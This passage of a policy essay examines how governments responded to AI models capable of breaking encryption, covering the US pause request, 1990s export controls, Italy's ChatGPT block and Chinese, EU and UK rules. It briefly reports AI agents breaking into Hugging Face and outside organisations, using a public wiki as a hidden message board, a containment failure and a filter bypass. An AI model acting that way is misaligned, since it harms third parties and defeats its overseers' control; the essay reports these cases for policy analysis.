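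Saying too little also causes trouble. The NSA urged an immediate acceleration on the same day that it and two other government offices denied any "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to judge the danger, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged. One US official reassured people that they did not have to hoard food. A hospital with a limited budget still can't find out which of its systems to replace first.

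### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, opposed slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American companies stop looking for weaknesses, their adversaries can continue, and defenders will learn of a weakness only after someone has used it. She favours careful disclosure and, according to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), wants organisations to build defences they can change easily. She co-founded Duality Technologies, a company that sells encryption-based products, but most cryptographers would agree with her about testing.

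Her argument is convincing over ten years but less convincing over six months. Adversaries may eventually make the same discovery, but the timing matters a great deal if the world's largest companies are replacing their systems in the meantime.

The best case for a pause starts with the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress. A finished attack might fit in a short file, and anyone who stole it would not need a frontier model or the computing power used to discover it. The companies largely oversee their own security, and OpenAI's had looked weak during the July containment failure.

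A pause would also do less harm now than it would have in the spring. The first discoveries gave governments and companies a reason to hurry, and eight large technology companies backed the official guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). A second attack on the same old methods would add little to that warning, and thieves could steal it.

In Mosca's terms, a pause helps if it delays the attackers by more than it delays the replacement. Suppose a pause keeps a stolen attack out of China's hands for an extra year but slows the replacement by two months, because some organisations relax when the bad news stops. The pause then reduces the exposure by ten months. If Chinese researchers were about to find the attack themselves, the pause gains no time and may lose those two months.

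The answer therefore depends on what the research attacks. There is a reasonable case for pausing work on new attacks against methods that everyone is already abandoning, but pausing tests of the replacements would be a serious mistake, because organisations could spend billions moving to a method that turns out to be weak. On 30 November, Anthropic published papers on a theoretical attack against the mathematics behind the new standards. The attack needs a quantum computer and has no practical effect today, but Anthropic wrote that the results lowered its long-term confidence in that mathematics, which the people choosing replacements need to know.

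Developers also have to test a model's abilities before release, because a company that refuses to check whether its new model can break encryption may sell one that can.

The reported request allowed some of this, since a small team could go on working. But the team would coordinate with the NSA, which also spies on foreign communications and might be tempted to keep a useful weakness secret. In this case the agency warned the public sooner than the companies expected, which counts in its favour. Still, a team that also answered to NIST and to independent cryptographers would be easier to trust. Anthropic had shown its November results to the government and to an outside group, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, before publishing them.

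### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The US government had tried to control cryptography before. In the early 1990s, its export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon. The government wanted to keep it away from foreign governments, criminals and terrorists so that the NSA could keep reading their messages. Companies could generally export products with keys of up to 40 bits, while Americans could use much longer ones.

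A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. Foreign customers noticed that American companies were selling them an inferior product.

People abroad also had alternatives to American encryption products. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, and the US government investigated him for three years without bringing charges. His supporters later printed the program's source code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

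The controls therefore cost American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone determined to have it. Online shopping needed good encryption, and the government was losing in court. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, although the court later withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export most consumer encryption products with keys of any length after a single review.

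Some of the harm outlasted the rules. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade keys and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

The 2026 request differs in important ways from the controls of the 1990s, so the failure of those controls doesn't show that restricting cryptographic knowledge never works. The old rules kept a defensive tool from people who needed it. The 2026 request concerned methods of attack, and a hospital can protect itself without them as long as somebody tells it what to replace. Officials in the 1990s also wanted foreigners' encryption to stay weak, whereas the NSA now wants organisations to strengthen theirs quickly.

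Substitutes were also much easier to produce in the 1990s, because programmers in dozens of countries could write encryption software from published mathematics. In late 2026, perhaps three American companies were known to have models capable of these discoveries, so a pause could delay attackers for a while. The length of the delay is unclear because nobody outside the companies knows how far their unreleased models were ahead of the leading Chinese ones.

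### Why officials would ask

The government has little power to make private research secret. Executive Order 13526, which sets the rules for classification, lets officials classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it. That covers work a company does for the NSA under contract, but generally not something its own staff discover with its own computers. The main exception is for nuclear weapons, where the Atomic Energy Act restricts certain information no matter who produces it, but Congress has passed no similar law for cryptography.

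The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government order that a patent application be kept secret. In 1978 it issued such an order to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, and withdrew the order within months after protests. The law doesn't apply to a company that doesn't apply for a patent.

An order against publication would face a First Amendment obstacle. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means forbidding speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge temporarily blocked a magazine article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. Justice Department lawyers had concluded in 1978 that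 export rules could not constitutionally stop private scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas.

A working attack on the encryption that protects banks would give the government a stronger argument than it had in most of these cases. But Anthropic and OpenAI did not want to publish one. Officials reportedly wanted them to stop looking, and it is unclear what law would let the government forbid a company from working on a mathematical problem. Existing export controls cover some technology for defeating encryption, so they could perhaps stop the companies from sharing an unpublished attack with foreign employees, but they would not stop an American researcher from finding another one.

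Formal action would also have revealed part of the secret. To defend an order in court, the government would have had to describe the danger to a judge, and foreign intelligence services would have learned from a public lawsuit that the weakness was real. A private request avoided that and could take effect the same day.

The request also suited officials who feared blame, as their earlier requests to developers had. They could tell Congress that they had acted, while the NSA could still say it wasn't slowing AI. Officials also had some leverage. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responded to the companies' joint statement by reminding them that they had promised in the voluntary White House accord to act responsibly.

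An earlier attempt at voluntary restraint had little effect. In 1981 a panel that included academics and the NSA's chief lawyer recommended that cryptographers let the agency see their papers before publication. Davida, who sat on the panel, dissented. Some researchers sent in their papers, but nobody had to, and public work on cryptography kept growing. The NSA could not reach an agreement with every mathematician, but in 2026 it had to persuade only a few companies, at least until more developers had models that could do the same work.

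## Governments that already had rules: China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Froman blames the June order's "ad hoc legal contortions" on a gap in American law. If he is right, governments that already have rules would be expected to act less abruptly. China has required developers to register public AI services since 2023, and the European Union can take a model off its market. Britain has no such power but runs one of the strongest AI testing institutes. None of the three is known to have cut off a frontier model overnight in 2026. But Italy did so in 2023 under one of the world's most developed privacy laws.

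### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI couldn't run ChatGPT there without processing such data, so it blocked Italian users.

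The authority's president signed the order under an urgency procedure, and the rest of its board confirmed it afterwards. The fault prompted the order, but most of his reasons concerned problems that had existed since ChatGPT came out four months earlier. OpenAI had not told people that it was using their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting it to train models, produced false statements about real people and did not check users' ages.

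On 11 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the block. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to that use, let them have false statements corrected or deleted, and ask users their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks, with a fuller privacy notice, an objection form and an age question. OpenAI said it could not yet correct errors inside the model, so it offered deletion. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

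Like the order against Anthropic, the Italian block applied a general law to one company, and in both cases the company cut off far more people than had done anything wrong. The Italian block lasted ten days longer. But the Garante published its order and then a list of required fixes, and OpenAI could appeal to a court, whereas Anthropic's users had to guess what would satisfy the US government.

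The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effect of the Italian block by comparing the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose. Most of the damage to these programmers therefore came from the suddenness. The block also became easier to evade over time, which is a weakness in a security measure.

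Froman's explanation may partly fit Italy, because nobody wrote Europe's privacy law with chatbots in mind, which left Italy with some of the same gap as the United States. But the Garante acted even faster in January 2025, when it had two years of experience with chatbots. It sent questions to the Chinese developer DeepSeek and allowed 20 days for an answer. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the Garante blocked it two days after sending the questions. The Garante could act this quickly because established law already gave it the power to do so.

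### China's review before release

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its developer must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. In practice this requirement applies to nearly every general-purpose chatbot. Developers had filed more than 700 models by the end of 2025.

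The developer tests its model and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, which runs its own checks before the national office decides. A 2024 technical document, which later became the basis of a national standard, lists 31 risks for developers to test for. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", including incitement to overthrow the state, separatism and terrorism. Others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringements of people's rights, such as privacy.

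Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering these risks, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The second limit stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse anything that sounds political. This is a rare case of a regulator setting numerical limits on both wrongful answers and wrongful refusals. Anthropic, by contrast, gave no figure for how much harmless work its new filter blocks.

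The same document tells developers to pay attention to models that might help someone write malicious software or make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these dangers. A safety framework that Chinese standards bodies updated in September 2025 covers them in more detail, but it isn't binding. The filing therefore places much stricter requirements on a model's public output than on its ability to harm computer networks.

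In 2026, Z.ai and Moonshot both published open-weight models with advanced hacking abilities, and one of the models matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. A review of chatbot answers would not necessarily have revealed these abilities. The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so they would not have covered a test like OpenAI's in July.

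After launch, the regulator can order a developer to correct a problem, and can suspend the service if the developer doesn't comply or the breach is serious. It can also have foreign services blocked. Companies can ask for administrative review or sue, but no leading developer is publicly known to have overturned a refusal by the regulator that way.

Even a system of prior review can begin abruptly. Two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 chatbot apps from its Chinese store, with no more warning to their users than Fable's users got. Apple told developers that the apps included content illegal in China.

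### What the European Union can order

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act. Article 55 lists the duties, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces its text. Developers must assess and reduce the risks, test their models (including by attacking them), secure them, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

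These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the meantime, the EU amended the Act, postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, or August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The amendments did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

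The Commission exercises those powers through its AI Office. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can first demand documents, then evaluate the model, and finally require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before that last step, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises the developer offers in it legally binding. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

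This procedure is slow for fines, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted thirteen days before the powers began, also allows emergency action. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a "prima facie finding", meaning that on first examination the developer appears to have broken the Act.

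The article on interim measures sets no notice period and no end date. A developer facing a fine can see the documents behind the Commission's preliminary findings and gets at least 21 days to answer them (the draft allowed 14, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*). Those rights come too late to stop an interim order. The developer could ask the EU's General Court to suspend the order, but it would stay in force unless the judges agreed.

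So the EU could legally take action much like the US government's in June. The main difference is that it would have to name a breach of the Act. In a case like Fable's, it might argue that a developer whose filters failed against a simple request had not done enough to reduce systemic risk. Amazon's bypass would be weak evidence for that, and the developer could say so in court.

An EU order would also do little to stop foreign attackers. It could take a model away from a hospital in Lyon while a criminal elsewhere kept using it to attack that hospital. American export controls at least target users abroad. When the EU restricts a model to prevent misuse, Europeans bear most of the disruption, while r may be close to zero. The power makes more sense as a threat, because a developer that wants to keep its European customers may fix the model for everyone.

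### What Brussels did with its powers

The AI Office began by asking companies for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. More than 30 companies received requests. The requests went mainly to developers that were not already talking to the office, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

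By then politicians were already complaining. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, objected that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. In early September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The company filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when. The date matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki activity for weeks.

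On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers had to get their models under control and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the EU's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by 24 November the Commission was asking for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed. The Commission had not announced any restriction, recall or fine by then.

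The Act may not cover these incidents. Some lawyers told reporters that its exemption for research and testing excludes them, but Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a model may fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it. The American Kill Switch Act has the same weakness. Legislators in both places wrote rules for products, and the most alarming incidents of the year then happened during tests.

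The EU also struggled to test the models that worried it. Reports in June disagreed about whether its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could use Mythos. A possible explanation, from Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026), is that Anthropic promised access in June but did not provide it until September. Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen* notes that both Anthropic and the US government had restricted the model in the meantime. By 10 September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but Anthropic had not given the agency its newer version, Mythos 5.1.

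ENISA got Mythos 5 through negotiation. The AI Office has a much stronger right on paper. Under the July regulation, it can demand any access that a developer's own employees have, including the weights, and can require the developer to switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. But the tests need staff, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. Christoph cites a recommendation by the policy group Pour Demain to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

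The EU AI Office has a small staff, so it depends on what developers tell it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that developers partly decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. Officials will find it harder to identify a breach of the Act if the company wrote the standard.

The events of autumn 2026 are still some evidence that standing powers make officials more patient. The Commission can show publicly that it is acting by sending a formal request for information, without affecting users. In June, American officials had few options between a phone call and an export order. However, standing powers also make inaction harder to excuse, because the Commission can't say it lacked the authority to act if an attack follows. In November, civil society groups and researchers, including the prominent computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged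 EU leaders to use all of these powers, up to removing models from the market.

### Testing without a power to block

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models, studies safeguards and advises ministers. But it has no statutory right to access models, and developers can ignore its findings.

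That arrangement worked badly at first. In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the institute anything close to pre-release access, although several had promised it at a summit the previous autumn. Two years later, the institute published results on Mythos Preview within days of its announcement and tested Fable's safeguards before launch. ENISA, an EU agency, had to wait until September for access to Mythos 5, even though the EU was about to gain legal powers over the same companies.

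The testers' skill probably explains much of the difference. A developer gains more from giving its best model to testers who can find holes in its safeguards than to an office that can't do much with it. Britain's close intelligence ties with the United States may also have helped. But a developer can end voluntary access whenever it wants, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse it.

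AISI's December finding that two OpenAI models could solve Zero Energy shows the limits of testing alone. The government could warn hospitals and ask OpenAI for stronger safeguards, but it had no law for ordering the models off the British market on that evidence. The lack of such a law protects Britain from some overreactions, but it would leave the country relying on OpenAI if the evidence ever justified a restriction.

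A determined minister might look for another law to use, as Lutnick did. Britain's data protection regulator came close to using privacy law this way in October 2023, when it issued a preliminary notice against Snap over My AI, a chatbot on Snapchat. It suspected that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks to children, and warned that it might order the company to stop. Snap kept the chatbot running and redid its assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024. Italy and Britain had almost the same privacy law, so officials' habits must also help explain why the Garante blocked first and the British regulator warned first.

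Germany's new AI security institute gives the EU another source of model tests. Under the AI Act, only the Commission can take a general-purpose model off the market, so the institute can't do so. Its test results could still help the AI Office, which is short of evaluators, and it might win developers' cooperation by being good at testing, as AISI did.

### Earlier, slower or easier to contest

| | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
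|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | Internet regulator | Commission, through the AI Office | Nobody, under a specific AI law |
| Evidence | Failed content tests, or a breach after launch | A breach or serious systemic risk; an apparent breach in an emergency | AISI's results carry no legal force |
| Speed | Before launch; suspension possible later | Months by the normal route; potentially days in an emergency | As fast as the developer agrees |
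| Appeal | Administrative review or a lawsuit, rarely visible | EU courts | No formal decision to appeal |

These cases don't support the claim that abrupt action comes mainly from immature governance. The Garante used an established power twice, and the EU added an emergency power to its rules just before enforcement began. Britain has the least law of the three and has acted the least abruptly. If a lack of rules were the main cause, Britain should have behaved more like Washington.

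Froman's argument about legal contortions is stronger. The Garante clearly had the power to restrict data processing, whereas lawyers still dispute whether access to Fable was an export. European officials also have to publish more, and a court can overturn their decisions. They know somebody may check their claims, which limits what they can safely say, but this doesn't restore access to a model on the first night of a restriction.

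Of the three, China's system makes the decision earliest. Blocking a model before launch is less disruptive than restricting it later, because no one is using it yet. But a review can only catch what it tests for, and a new way around the model's safeguards can appear three days after approval, as Amazon's did with a model that American testers had already examined.

### The price of waiting for approval

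Prior review regularly delays releases. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the public in China on 31 August, five and a half months later, after regulators approved a first group of models. Some of that delay came from waiting for the rules themselves, so a typical review is probably shorter.

Users in the EU have also waited longer for some AI products. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after the Irish data protection regulator asked for more information. Meta's assistant reached the EU in March 2025, about eighteen months after its American launch. Privacy regulators had more to do with these delays than the AI Act, which doesn't require approval before release.

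If a government reviews four new frontier models a year and delays each by 30 days, users lose a total of 120 days of access to new models. One 18-day shutdown a year would do the same total harm only if each day of shutdown did nearly seven times as much harm as a day of delay. If shutdowns happened once every five years, each day would have to do about 33 times as much.

A day of shutdown does more harm than a day of delay, because it interrupts work and people can't prepare. For a bank that has built its security around one model, 33 times as much harm may be plausible. For most customers of Fable, which had been on sale for three days, it is hard to believe. The case for review before release would therefore have to rest on catching dangerous models, since avoiding an occasional shutdown would rarely justify the delay. That case is weak when the tests concentrate on political content,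 and stronger when they measure what an attacker could do and finish in days.
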